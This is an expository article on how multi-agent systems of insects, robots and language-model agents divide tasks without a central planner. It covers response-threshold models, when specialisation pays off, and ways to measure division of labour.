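# Specialised roles in large multi-agent systems: how tasks come to be divided without a central planner

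## What emergent task allocation is

Task allocation is the process that determines which members of a group work on which tasks, and how many work on each. An ant colony has to collect food, tend larvae and repair its nest at once, and a fleet of robots or a set of cooperating programs faces a similar problem. A planner can hand out the work. Allocation is emergent when there is no planner and the split results from members deciding separately, each using what it can sense or learn nearby.

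The members of these systems are called agents, and they may be insects, robots, learning programs, or language models set up to take actions. An agent chooses a task when some rule inside it leads to that task and not another; Radeva, Dornhaus and colleagues (2017) note in *Costs of task allocation with local feedback* that the word implies no free will. Task allocation is emergent when no one decides, while the work is going on, that a particular agent should switch tasks. An engineer may still have written the rule that every agent follows, or natural selection may have shaped it.

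### A hundred agents and two tasks

Suppose that 100 agents have to keep two tasks going, foraging and cleaning, and that neither task is ever finished. Each task has a stimulus, a signal of unmet need that the agents can sense. It rises when they neglect the task and falls when they work on it. Duarte, Pen and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, simulated insect colonies of this size with the following rule for each task:

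S(t+1) = S(t) + 1 − 0.03 × n(t)

S(t) is the stimulus at time step t, and n(t) is the number of agents working on the task in that step. The stimulus grows by 1 per step and each working agent reduces it by 0.03, but it can't fall below zero. The stimulus stays constant when n = 1/0.03, or about 33 agents. That figure is the task's demand, the amount of work it needs per unit of time. If only 20 agents forage, foraging has a deficit of about 13 agents, and its stimulus rises by 0.4 per step.

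The two tasks together need about 67 agents, so this population has 1.5 times as many agents as it needs. That ratio is its spare capacity. A third of the agents are idle, but idleness is also common in real insect colonies. Radeva and colleagues report that more than half of a colony often appears to be doing nothing.

No agent in the example knows any of these numbers. Each has a response threshold for each task, which is the level of stimulus at which it becomes likely to take up the task. In Duarte and colleagues' version, an agent senses the stimulus with a small random error and is willing to work if the result reaches its threshold. An agent willing to do both tasks picks one at random, and an agent willing to do neither stays idle. Other versions replace the sharp cut-off with a probability that rises smoothly. Duarte and colleagues compare the process to a shared kitchen, where the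 person bothered by a small pile of dirty dishes ends up doing most of the washing-up.

Now suppose half the agents have a threshold of 5 for foraging and 20 for cleaning, and the other half have the reverse. All the agents start idle. After about five steps both stimuli reach 5, so the first half starts to forage and the second half starts to clean. Fifty agents are more than either task needs, so each stimulus falls a little, some agents stop, and the level hovers around 5 with roughly 33 agents working on each task. Neither stimulus gets near 20, so no agent takes up the other task. The agents in each half are now specialists, because over time they do one task consistently more than other agents do. Division of labour is the pattern across the whole population, in which agents differ consistently in what they do. Forager and cleaner are roles, meaning lasting patterns of behaviour tied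 to a task, whether or not anyone has named them.

If 30 of the foragers disappear, the remaining 20 cannot keep up. The foraging stimulus rises by 0.4 per step, and after nearly 40 steps it approaches 20, where some of the cleaners begin to forage. The population has adjusted, slowly, without any messages or orders.

In this example, the number of agents working on a task at balance depends only on how fast the stimulus grows and how much each worker reduces it, as long as enough agents are willing to work. Duarte and colleagues derived this from the stimulus equation. The thresholds determine only which agents do the work and how long the population takes to reach balance.

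### Meeting demand, having specialists and naming roles

A population can therefore meet demand without any specialists. If all 100 agents have a threshold of 5 for both tasks, about 33 will still be working on each task at balance, but every agent will drift between the two. The model of Radeva and colleagues also has no specialists. All its workers are identical, each supplies one unit of work, and a task is satisfied once the units supplied equal or exceed its demand.

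Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, argues that real colonies are mostly like this too. She finds so little evidence of lasting individual specialisation that she wants biologists to stop using the phrase "division of labour" for insect workers. Fewell and Bronstein (2025), in *Mutualism and division of labour*, keep the phrase but use it to mean the degree to which different individuals specialise on different tasks, and they count a bee that collects only pollen for a time as specialised. Much of the disagreement is about duration. A bee may specialise for an afternoon but do many tasks over its life, so a claim that a population has specialists means little without a stated period of observation.

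Specialists can also leave demand unmet, even in a population that would score perfectly on any measure of specialisation. This happens if the two halves in the earlier example become rigid, so that foragers never clean and cleaners never forage, and the foraging stimulus grows by 2 per step instead of 1. Foraging now needs 67 agents and cleaning needs 33, which is exactly the 100 available. But only 50 will forage, so the foraging stimulus rises by 0.5 per step indefinitely while about 17 cleaners have nothing to do.

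Duarte and colleagues let thresholds evolve in colonies that did best when three quarters of their work went to one task. About a third of the colonies became highly specialised, yet the share of work going to the favoured task stayed well below three quarters. The agents were responding to stimuli, which still grew at the same rate for both tasks. If the signal that agents sense poorly reflects what the group needs, specialisation does not correct the mismatch.

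Naming a role is also different from specialising in it, which is easy to see with language-model agents because they can produce a job title on request. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) let such agents pick their own roles for each new task. Groups of eight agents came up with 5,006 different role names but showed hardly any lasting specialisation, since an agent's role on one task was little guide to its role on the next.

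A job title may not even change how an agent works on its task. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) told a language model that it was a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer and gave it prediction problems to solve. On a data set of Yelp reviews, its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100, was about 42 with each title and with none. Instructions that set out an expert's procedure raised the score to 96 without a title. Conversely, ants in some species have stable patterns of work without having titles.

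### Where the ideas came from

*Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* (Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues, 2025) traces the study of division of labour in human societies from Plato, Xenophon and Aristotle to Adam Smith. Smith thought it had raised production more than anything else in history, because people improve with practice and lose time when they change jobs. Writers also looked to the beehive as a model society, but queens lay eggs and do not direct the workers. According to *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*, the hierarchy those writers saw in the hive owed more to the politics of their day than to bees.

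From the 1960s the biologist Edward O. Wilson explained the organisation of ant colonies largely by the workers' bodies. He argued that ants of different sizes suited different tasks, and that natural selection supplied the right number of each. His own later experiments showed that size and task were only loosely matched. *Pheidole* ants have small workers, the minors, and large ones, the majors. *Task allocation and self-assembly in swarms* (Moen, 2021) recounts that when Wilson made minors scarce in 1984, majors took up work that minors usually do. By the mid-1990s other experiments had shown that a worker's task depends on how many workers are available, what materials are at hand and how many nestmates are busy elsewhere. Gordon introduced the term "task allocation" to shift the question from what makes an ant a forager to how an ant comes to be foraging right now.

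Response thresholds offered one answer. Robinson had proposed the concept for honeybees, according to *Verification of mathematical models of response threshold through statistical characterisation*, and in the 1990s Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg turned it into equations. Their 1998 paper showed that fixed differences in threshold could explain what Wilson had seen in *Pheidole*. When the low-threshold minors are gone, the stimulus rises until it reaches the majors' higher threshold. *Ants in a Labyrinth* lists evidence for response thresholds in ants, bumblebees, honeybees, wasps and termites. But the early model assumed that workers already differed, so it could not explain where specialists come from. Later versions let thresholds change with a worker's experience, or evolve.

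Engineers applied the same rules to robots. In *Ant-like task allocation and recruitment in cooperative robots* (2000), groups of robots running ant-inspired rules foraged more efficiently than single robots and kept more energy in reserve, although the advantage shrank as groups grew, probably because the robots got in each other's way. *The call of duty* tested thresholds for allocating tasks among up to twelve real robots. People wrote the rules in these experiments, but in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* (2015), Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues used simulated evolution to find them, and identical robots came to split one job into successive stages that different robots carried out. Reinforcement learning let agents learn such rules by trial and error within their own lifetimes. Agents built on language models can read a description of the work and propose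 a part for themselves, and Dochkina's largest groups had 256 such agents.

### Six mechanisms and the information they need

These lines of work have left a designer with six broad ways to get a population to divide its tasks.

| Mechanism | How the work comes to be divided | What an agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | An agent takes up a task when the stimulus passes a level that never changes. | The stimulus for each task |
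| Thresholds changed by experience | Doing a task lowers an agent's threshold for it and neglect raises it, so small early differences can grow. | The stimulus, and its own recent work |
| Selection over generations | Rules that served their group well pass, with random changes, to the next generation. | Whatever cues the inherited rule uses; the selection step needs a score for performance |
| Reinforcement learning | An agent tries actions and comes to favour those that brought reward. | Its own observations and a reward signal, over many trials |
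| Bids and coalitions | Agents offer to do a job at a stated cost or value, or form a team for it, and the best offer wins. | Which jobs are open, its own cost, and messages from others |
| Self-chosen roles | Language-model agents read the task and define their own part in it. | The task description and, preferably, what other agents plan or have done |

The boundaries are not sharp. Moen points out that a high bid is similar to a low threshold, since the agent most ready to do a job gets it either way. But bidding agents must exchange messages, while agents with thresholds can judge the need from the task itself.

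Radeva and colleagues found that the speed of allocation depends on whether agents can quickly sense the need for work they are not currently doing. How easily they can do so varies by task. Every bee can feel when the hive is too warm, but workers may notice a hole in the nest wall only if they are beside it. Help will then be slow to arrive even if each agent follows a good rule.

### The alternative: central assignment

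A planner can consider both tasks and all 100 agents at once, which no single agent in the example can do. If the agents are identical, the planner simply sends 34 to each task and lets the rest wait. Its main advantage comes when agents differ. If each job needs one agent and the planner has a score for every pairing, standard algorithms quickly find the best possible matching, whereas agents following local cues are not guaranteed to find it.

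The planner needs messages to get that view and act on it. In the example, this could mean 100 reports to the planner and 100 orders back in every round, and the orders are out of date if demand changes faster than the round trip. Computation can also be a burden. Radeva and colleagues cite a proof that task allocation is NP-hard in one model where individuals differ in how well they do different work, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The problem remains hard without a planner, and a decentralised population usually reaches only an approximate answer.

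The planner is also a single point of failure, since the whole allocation stops or goes wrong with it. Kang and Theraulaz (2015), in *Dynamical models of task organization in social insect colonies*, count robustness among the main advantages of decentralised colonies, along with the ability to reorganise as they grow and the simplicity of each member. Gordon adds that such a system survives losses because its members can replace one another, which specialisation makes harder. In her example, a restaurant with more chefs than it needs can lose a few, but its janitors cannot cook in their place. A population of rigid specialists may therefore break down when one group fails, even if it has no planner.

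Dochkina's experiments compared a planner with alternatives, using eight agents that ran the same language model on the same difficult tasks. A second model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1. When one agent assigned roles to all the others, the group scored 0.640. Agents that chose their roles simultaneously, knowing only who had done what on earlier tasks, duplicated one another's work and scored 0.503. Agents that chose in a fixed order, each reading the finished work of those before it, scored 0.724. The tasks were synthetic and no human checked the grades, so the exact margins may not be reliable. Still, one group that chose its own roles did worse than the planned group and the other did better, and those two groups differed mainly in what each agent could see before it chose.

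## Deciding whether specialisation is worth having

A population of agents can meet demand without specialists, so its designer has to decide whether to encourage them. Specialists avoid losing time when switching tasks, and practice may make them faster. They may also get in each other's way less often, and they can divide up a job that several agents cannot do side by side. But rigid specialists become a liability when demand shifts to another task or several of them fail at once.

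### A break-even calculation

Suppose a generalist loses 2 steps changing task after every 8 steps of work. It might spend those 2 steps travelling, fetching a tool or working out where the last agent stopped. The generalist is therefore productive 80% of the time. A specialist never switches, but it has nothing to do when its task already has enough workers. If both work equally fast, specialists get more done only if they are idle less than 20% of the time.

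If a population has 50 foragers and 50 cleaners, and the two tasks together need exactly 100 agents, the value of specialisation depends on how the work is split. When foraging needs 60 agents and cleaning needs 40, ten cleaners are idle, so the specialists supply 90 agents' worth of work, while 100 generalists supply 80. When foraging needs 70 and cleaning needs 30, the two populations do the same amount of work. If the split is more uneven than that, the generalists do more.

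Total output can be the wrong measure, though. In the earlier example of rigid specialists, where 50 foragers faced work for 67, the population supplied 83 agents' worth of work, slightly more than generalists would. But it covered only 75% of the foraging, while generalists could have covered 80% of both tasks. If the worst-served task limits the whole group, as when a colony is too short of food to gain much from a clean nest, generalists are the better choice here.

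Once skill enters the calculation, specialists produce more when

(1 + g) × (1 − i) > w / (w + c)

where w is the number of steps a generalist works between switches, c is the number it loses on each switch, g is the fraction by which a specialist works faster, and i is the share of time for which mismatch idles it. If practice makes specialists 25% faster, they can be idle for up to 36% of the time and still come out ahead. If they are 10% slower, the limit drops to about 11%. Generalists can also do better by switching less often. One that works 38 steps before losing 2 is productive 95% of the time, although it responds more slowly when demand changes.

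The value of specialisation depends on how much demand varies as well as on its average. If foraging needs 70 of 100 agents one day and 30 the next, with cleaning needing the rest, two groups of 50 specialists match the average demand, but 20 agents are idle every day. The choice between specialists and generalists matters less when there is spare capacity. If the tasks need only 67 agents in total, 100 generalists that lose a fifth of their time still do the work of 80, which is enough.

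### Whether specialists do better work

Biologists have often assumed that g is positive in insects, because specialists get more practice or have bodies suited to their task. In *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, Dornhaus (2008) tested this on *Temnothorax albipennis*, a species whose workers all have the same body shape. She marked 1,142 ants from 11 colonies and filmed them carrying brood to a new nest, foraging for honey solution, foraging for dead flies and collecting sand grains for a nest wall. She measured an ant's specialisation in a task as that task's share of all the ant's trips, and its efficiency as the average duration of its first two trips.

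Specialists were no faster than other ants at carrying brood or at either kind of foraging, and they were slower at collecting sand. The colonies had plenty of room to improve, since the fastest brood trip took 100 seconds and the slowest 4,363. Yet the most efficient ants did not do most of the work, which often fell to the specialists.

Specialists might be better in ways that trip duration doesn't measure, such as carrying a larger load or watching for predators, but Dornhaus thought these unlikely to make up for such large differences in speed. A more important limitation for a designer is that she filmed moving, building and foraging at least a week apart. This let her see each ant's preferences without interference from a more urgent task, but the ants seldom had to switch, so the results provide little information about c. She lists lower switching costs as one benefit that specialisation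 might still have. Herman, Walton and Rueppell (2025), in *The Weak Worker Hypothesis*, cite later work that linked task switching to delays in a related ant, *Temnothorax rugatulus*.

Studies of other insects without physically distinct worker types give little more support for specialisation than *Temnothorax* does. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists* reports that specialisation was a disadvantage to foragers in wasp colonies. In *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation*, experimenters removed brood carriers from ant colonies and found that the specialists were inflexible and no more efficient. Inflexibility without a gain in efficiency is the worst combination for the break-even calculation, because g is zero and i rises whenever demand changes.

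The evidence for specialisation is better in species whose workers differ physically. Large workers of *Pheidole dentata* win more fights than small ones. Gordon describes an experiment in which Wilson gave leaves to groups of leafcutter ants sorted by size. Ants with heads about 2.2 mm wide, the size that usually cuts hard vegetation, cut more leaf for their weight than ants with heads of 1.1 or 3.1 mm. She adds that nobody knows how much the other ants' slower cutting would have harmed the colony. According to Dornhaus, under 15% of ant genera have physically distinct workers.

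Practice can matter too. Bees, for example, need time to learn how to handle a particular kind of flower. But in several of the ant studies that Dornhaus reviews, most of the improvement came right after the first attempt. A generalist can catch up quickly on a task like that, so g will be small however long the specialist practises. Identical robots running a fixed program gain nothing from practice, but robots with different grippers may resemble *Pheidole*.

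The Weak Worker Hypothesis explains why specialists might exist even if they have no special skill. Herman and colleagues propose that an insect's response threshold depends on how badly the problem affects it. The bees that suffer most from heat would then be the first to fan their wings and cool the hive. This gives the colony an early response. It also leads different workers to take up different tasks, as long as a bee that is sensitive to heat isn't equally sensitive to cold and hunger.

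To test this, the researchers blew hot air into two hives until bees began to fan at the entrance, by which time the inside had warmed from 29 °C to 34 °C. They collected 42 fanners and 41 nearby bees that were not fanning, kept them overnight, and then placed each in its own tube in a water bath at 48 °C. The fanners died sooner. The researchers call the result preliminary because they used only two colonies, knew the ages of few of the bees, and could not completely rule out that fanning itself had weakened the fanners. They also did not measure whether fanners cool a hive better than other bees would, or whether a colony with more varied workers survives better. The experiment therefore concerns which bees respond first and leaves open whether specialisation is worth having. But it gives designers a reason not to treat a low threshold as a sign of skill.

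### Jobs that agents cannot do in parallel

Even equally skilled agents may do better by dividing a job into parts. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that whether they do depends on how much faster the work would go if a second agent did the whole job alongside the first. They adapted Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the maximum gain from extra processors when part of a program has to run in sequence.

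Each subtask has a capacity B, the number of agents that can work on it at once before they run out of space or equipment. Adding the Nth agent speeds up that subtask by a factor

s = min(N, B) / min(N − 1, B)

If subtask k takes a fraction f(k) of the total time, the speed-up for the whole job is

S = 1 / [f(1)/s(1) + f(2)/s(2) + … + f(m)/s(m)]

For two agents, s is 2 if both can do a subtask at once and 1 if only one can. Mieczkowski and colleagues predict that agents will be generalists when S is high and specialists when S is low.

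Suppose a soup needs 10 steps of cooking and 10 steps of fetching and serving. With two pots and enough room, two agents can each make their own soup, and S is 2. With one pot, only the fetching and serving can run in parallel, so S = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33, and a second generalist adds only a third to the output. It may be better for one agent to bring onions while the other fetches bowls and serves. The formula does not calculate what two such specialists would produce, so a low S is a reason to try specialists but does not guarantee that they will do better.

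The researchers tested the prediction in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents earn a shared reward for delivering soup. They trained pairs by reinforcement learning in 3,200 kitchens and scored specialisation from 0, when both agents did the same mix of actions, to 1, when their actions did not overlap. The correlation between S and specialisation was about −0.49. In a smaller experiment that held kitchen size constant, it was −0.67, and a classifier using S correctly labelled about 91% of test cases as high or low specialisation. Average specialisation fell from 0.68 with one pot to 0.28 with two.

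These figures show what the agents learned to do, which isn't always what would have earned the most reward. When the researchers enlarged the kitchen without changing the best strategy, pairs making three-onion soup became more specialised and less successful. Among the kitchens that also gave agents more space to explore, average specialisation rose from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.75 in the largest, while average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that agents settle on narrow roles because these are easier to learn. A designer who sees specialists emerge from training should therefore compare them with generalists before concluding that the task requires specialists.

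The formula also leaves out the losses from switching tasks, differences in skill and the effort of coordinating a larger team. Handing work from one specialist to another can add work too. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), some robots carried objects to their destination, while other teams used "droppers" to leave objects in an intermediate store and "collectors" to take them on. The generalists did better, even though they could get in one another's way. A generalist had to find and grasp each object only once, whereas in a specialist team two robots had to do so. Testing each specialist alone would not have shown how well a team would perform. Two collectors that had performed equally well during evolution formed the best and the worst specialist teams when paired with the same dropper, because one searched the store more evenly.

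Rigid roles can make such dependence worse. In *Too Many Specialists*, Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) simulated a kitchen in which some agents refused any task outside their skill. When all the agents refused such tasks, the team completed significantly fewer meals, because an agent that would only grill stood idle while others needed help. Output partly recovered when the specialists also sought out suitable work early.

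### Rewards that favour different behaviour

Whether agents should specialise can also depend on how their efforts determine the team's reward. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) give each agent one unit of effort to divide among tasks. One rule, T, turns the efforts on a task into a score for that task. Another rule, U, combines the task scores into the team's reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward the team can get when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can get when they must all divide it in the same way.

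Whether diversity brings a gain depends on the curvature of two rules: T, which turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and U, which combines the task scores into the reward. A rule is Schur-convex if its result never falls when the same total is spread more unequally, and Schur-concave if its result never rises. If T is strictly Schur-convex for every task and the reward increases with every task score, diversity brings a gain, unless every best plan for identical agents puts all their effort into one task. If T is Schur-concave, diversity brings no gain. There is also no gain if the task scores always add up to the same total and U is strictly Schur-convex.

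With two agents and two tasks, the possibilities are easy to work out by hand:

| What counts on each task | What counts for the team | Best reward when agents act alike | Best reward when they may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest effort | The worst-served task | 0.5 | 1 |
| The largest effort | The average of the tasks | 0.5 | 1 |
| The largest effort | The best-served task | 1 | 1 |
| The average effort | The worst-served task | 0.5 | 0.5 |
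| The smallest effort | The worst-served task | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When two agents search two rooms, the result in each room depends on the largest effort made there, because one thorough searcher is enough. The agents do better if each takes one room than if each half-searches both. When they lift a heavy object together, the result depends more on the smallest effort, because one agent's extra effort can't replace the other's.

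These values assume that agents can split their effort. If each agent has to choose one task at a time and average effort counts, two identical agents both choose the same task and the other task scores zero, so a team judged by its worst-served task does gain from diversity. But agents can differ at each moment without specialising, as when two searchers cover two rooms and swap every hour. The condition in Amir and colleagues therefore identifies when agents should do different things at the same time, while switching costs and skill determine whether each should keep its task.

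The researchers first tested the theory in a game with four agents and four tasks, where trained agents reached exactly the predicted gains. They then used the same reward rules in simulations where agents had to move around. When agents navigated to several goals, diversity helped only under the two combinations of rules that the theory predicted. Both scored each goal by the largest effort any agent put into it, but one rewarded the team for its worst-served goal and the other for the average across goals. The theory also predicted which rewards would favour diversity when two chasers pursued two targets, and its predictions also held in a football drill where one agent had to score and the other had to block an opponent.

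In these learning experiments, each agent in the diverse teams had its own neural network, while agents in the uniform teams shared one. The advantage of separate networks disappeared when agents with a shared network could sense enough about one another, because they could then act differently anyway. Agents therefore don't always need to be built differently to behave differently. An open question is how the reward rules interact with movement, switching costs and other complications that arise over time.

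### Language-model agents and the cost of changing role

Language-model agents seem to be the strongest case for generalists. An agent can go from writing code to reviewing it as soon as its instructions change, without travelling or retraining. If c is close to zero, a generalist is productive nearly all the time, and even a small mismatch with demand makes equally skilled specialists the worse choice. Dochkina's agents took on new roles from task to task.

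There is also a theoretical argument that one model can be enough. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model's excess loss, which is its prediction error above the unavoidable minimum. If a model has no excess loss on an even mixture of tasks, it has none on any of them, so it matches every specialist at that specialist's own task. A specialist that ignores a distinction needed only for another task will do worse on that task.

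The argument applies to a generalist that has already reached the ideal. Real models have limited capacity, and Turner, Arumugam and colleagues point out in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* that improving an architecture for one task often makes it worse at others. Fine-tuning, which trains a general model further on one kind of work, can create the same trade-off. An agent specialised this way cannot recover its lost abilities by reading a new job description. The group has to retrain the agent or load a different model, so c is no longer small.

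Even when the model stays the same, context can make it inefficient to switch agents between roles. An agent that has spent an hour on one part of a large program has already read the relevant files and seen which fixes failed. Its replacement must read the files itself or rely on a summary, which may leave something out. Memory that persists between jobs increases the first agent's advantage, although a shared store of notes reduces it. A new role may also require software that is not running or access that the agent does not have. An operator may want that barrier, since an agent that can change a payment system probably shouldn't take on new roles freely.

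The choice also depends on the kind of work. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) defines specialists by what they can interpret, not by how consistently they do one task. Groups of generalists did better at generating ideas, choosing and coordinating, while specialists with a few generalist mediators did better at negotiating. Some jobs may be better done with fewer agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 configurations of language-model agents with matched budgets and found that extra agents helped on tasks that split into separate parts but could severely harm performance on sequential tasks that used many tools. A low S in the kitchen model would suggest specialists for such a sequential task, but a single agent avoids handovers.

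A designer can measure the effect of switching roles by giving an agent the same job twice, once after similar work and once after work in a different role, and comparing the time, computation and errors. If the agent needs 2 extra minutes of reading for every 8 minutes of useful work, it is productive 80% of the time, the same as the generalist.

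## Measuring specialisation and the quality of an allocation

The break-even calculation needs figures for idleness and switching, which a designer can get only from a record of what the agents did. A basic log has one line per agent per time step, giving the time, the agent, and its current task or "idle". The log should also include each task's demand, because a designer can't tell what was left undone from a list of who did what.

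The task entry has to come from agents' behaviour, since job titles are a poor substitute, as Dochkina's count of role names showed. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) describes a better test, in which groups of language-model agents, including a Planner and an Executor, worked on mathematics problems. The researchers counted how often every agent gave its own final answer in the first round. This happened at most 12% of the time with role instructions and at least 84.6% of the time without them, mainly because the Planner started answering too. The roles therefore changed what agents did, although they didn't improve the first answer. The size of the change is hard to interpret because the instructions without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer.

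### How well the agent predicts the task

Gorelick, Bertram and colleagues (2004), in *Normalized mutual entropy in biology*, proposed a measure of division of labour based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a specialised population, you can predict an agent's task fairly well if you know which agent it is. Gorelick and Bertram (2010), in *Multi-Way Multi-Group Segregation and Diversity Indices*, explain the idea with the example of a university where physics employs mostly men and women's studies mostly women, so you can predict a person's sex fairly well from their department.

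Entropy measures the uncertainty, in bits:

H(task) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

I(agent; task) = H(task) − H(task | agent)

Here p(t) is the share of all acts that went to task t, and H(task | agent) is the average entropy of each agent's mix of tasks, weighted by the number of acts each agent performed.

Suppose agents A and B each do task 1 nine times and task 2 once, while C and D do the reverse. Each task accounts for 20 of the 40 acts, so the task entropy, H(task), is 1 bit. Each agent's mix of tasks has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits. The mutual information between agent and task is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Dividing by the task entropy gives a normalised score of 0.53, so knowing which agent acted removes 53% of the uncertainty about the task.

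One can also divide by the entropy of the agents, which is 2 bits when four agents do equal amounts of work. The result, 0.27, is the share of uncertainty about the agent that is removed by knowing the task. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists* reports an index for each direction and an overall one. The two directional indices can differ greatly in a large population. If 100 perfect specialists are split evenly between two tasks, knowing the agent removes all uncertainty about the task, which gives a score of 1. Knowing the task still leaves 50 possible agents, so the score in that direction is only 0.15.

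An allocation can also score highly when the workload is very uneven. If agent A performs task 1 in 97 acts and B, C and D each perform task 2 once, knowing which agent acted is always enough to identify the task, so the normalised score is 1. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs specialisation with utilisation, the entropy of the agents' shares of the work divided by its maximum. Utilisation is 0.12 in this example, compared with 1 when all four agents perform ten acts each.

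Davtyan and colleagues trained four neural networks to fill in hidden parts of images from six sources, such as aerial photographs and faces. They credited each image to the network with the lowest error on it, so their score reflects which network is best at an image, not which one handles it. Splitting the training images at random gave almost perfect utilisation, 0.999, but a specialisation score of only 0.011, so an even workload is not evidence of specialisation. Even when the researchers used the best of these networks for each image, accuracy was 0.650, slightly below the 0.653 of one network trained on everything. Splitting the images by content raised specialisation to 0.957 and accuracy to 0.678, with utilisation at 0.962.

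### Allowing for chance

Four identical agents that toss a coin before each act will rarely end up with identical records. One might do task 1 seven times out of ten and another four times, and the mutual information will be above zero even though the agents don't differ. *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, a study of human choices, subtracts an estimate of this bias known as the Miller–Madow correction:

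bias = (number of agents − 1) × (number of tasks − 1) / (2N ln 2)

N is the number of acts. For four agents, two tasks and 40 acts (ten per agent), the bias is 3 / (80 × 0.693), or about 0.054 bits. To reduce it, the designer needs more acts per agent, because recording more agents doesn't help if each record stays the same length. With 100 agents and ten acts each, the bias is 0.071 bits.

The formula is least reliable for short records, where the bias matters most. *Bias in O-Information Estimation* notes that the formula assumes every outcome has occurred many times. In our example, agent A did task 2 only once.

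Another way to correct the score for chance, without the formula, is to shuffle the 40 task entries and deal ten to each agent. Each agent still has ten acts and each task still has 20, but only chance now links agents to tasks. Averaging the mutual information over many shuffles gives about 0.058 bits, so the corrected score is 0.531 − 0.058 = 0.473 bits. Only about one shuffle in twenty exceeds 0.15 bits, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the original pattern. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, which uses this kind of subtraction on brain recordings, warns that the corrected value is slightly too low when the true one is high.

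Shuffling single entries gives misleading results if the entries aren't separate decisions. Suppose each of four agents tosses a coin once and then works on the chosen task for ten steps. The log again has 40 entries, but they record only four choices. Unless all four coins land the same way, knowing which agent made an entry is enough to predict its task perfectly, and a comparison with shuffled entries makes this look highly significant. Treating each unbroken stretch of work as one act removes the false confidence. Four choices are still too few to show whether the agents have habits, so the log has to run long enough for each agent to choose again several times.

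### Whether agents keep their tasks

A specialist's behaviour in one period should predict its behaviour in the next. To test this, a designer can divide the log into windows, rank the agents in each window by the share of time they spent on a task, and compare the rankings. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, did so when tracking ants. With n agents and no ties, the Spearman rank correlation is

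ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is an agent's change in rank. If four agents spend 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of one window foraging, and 80%, 85%, 15% and 20% of the next, the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Each d² is 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

Ranks ignore the size of the differences between agents. Agents that forage for 51%, 50%, 49% and 48% of the time in every window score a perfect 1, though for most purposes they are generalists. The standard deviation of the agents' time shares measures the size of these differences, so it helps to report it as well. It is 0.4 for agents A to D, whose shares of task 1 are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1.

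The average share would be useless here because it is 0.5, the same as if all four agents split their time evenly. Grouping agents can hide differences between them in the same way. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour* calculates its entropies across five size classes of a cichlid fish. These entropies can show whether size predicts task, but not whether two fish of the same size behave differently.

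Specialisation can also be measured by the fraction of steps in which agents stay on the same task as in the previous step. *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor* divides that fraction by the value expected from chance and subtracts 1. With two equally common tasks, an agent would stay on the same task half the time by chance, so an agent that stays 95% of the time scores 0.95/0.5 − 1 = 0.9. The maximum score depends on how the work is split between tasks. If one of the two tasks takes 75% of the work, the value expected from chance is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and perfect specialists score only 0.6.

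These measures can disagree completely. The table shows their values, corrected for chance, for four agents that share two tasks equally, in a long log divided into windows of 20 steps.

| What the agents do | Mutual information within a window | Mutual information over the whole log | Rank correlation between windows | Staying index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one task throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
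| Swap tasks after every window | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Alternate at every step | 0 | 0 | Undefined, since all shares are equal | −1 |
| Choose at random at every step | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

In *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, simulated insects that kept all the food they gathered alternated strictly between tasks. They nursed until they were hungry, foraged, and then nursed again, which gave a staying index of −1. When foragers and nurses shared food equally, the index rose above 0.5.

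The second row shows why mutual information should be calculated over more than one period. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance* calculates it for bumblebees, both for each day and for all the days together. A pooled figure much lower than the daily ones would suggest that bees specialise for a day and then switch tasks.

### Comparing learned policies

When a population has no clear list of tasks to log, a designer can instead compare the agents' policies, if the agents learned their behaviour. A policy gives the probability of each action for whatever the agent observes. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, record observations while a team is running, feed the same observations to every agent's policy, and measure how far apart the resulting action probabilities are. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort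 needed to turn one probability distribution into the other. If two robots choose speeds with the same spread but averages of 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, the distance is 0.6.

With d(i, j) as the average distance between agents i and j, System Neural Diversity, or SND, is the average over all pairs:

SND = 2 / [n(n − 1)] × Σ d(i, j)

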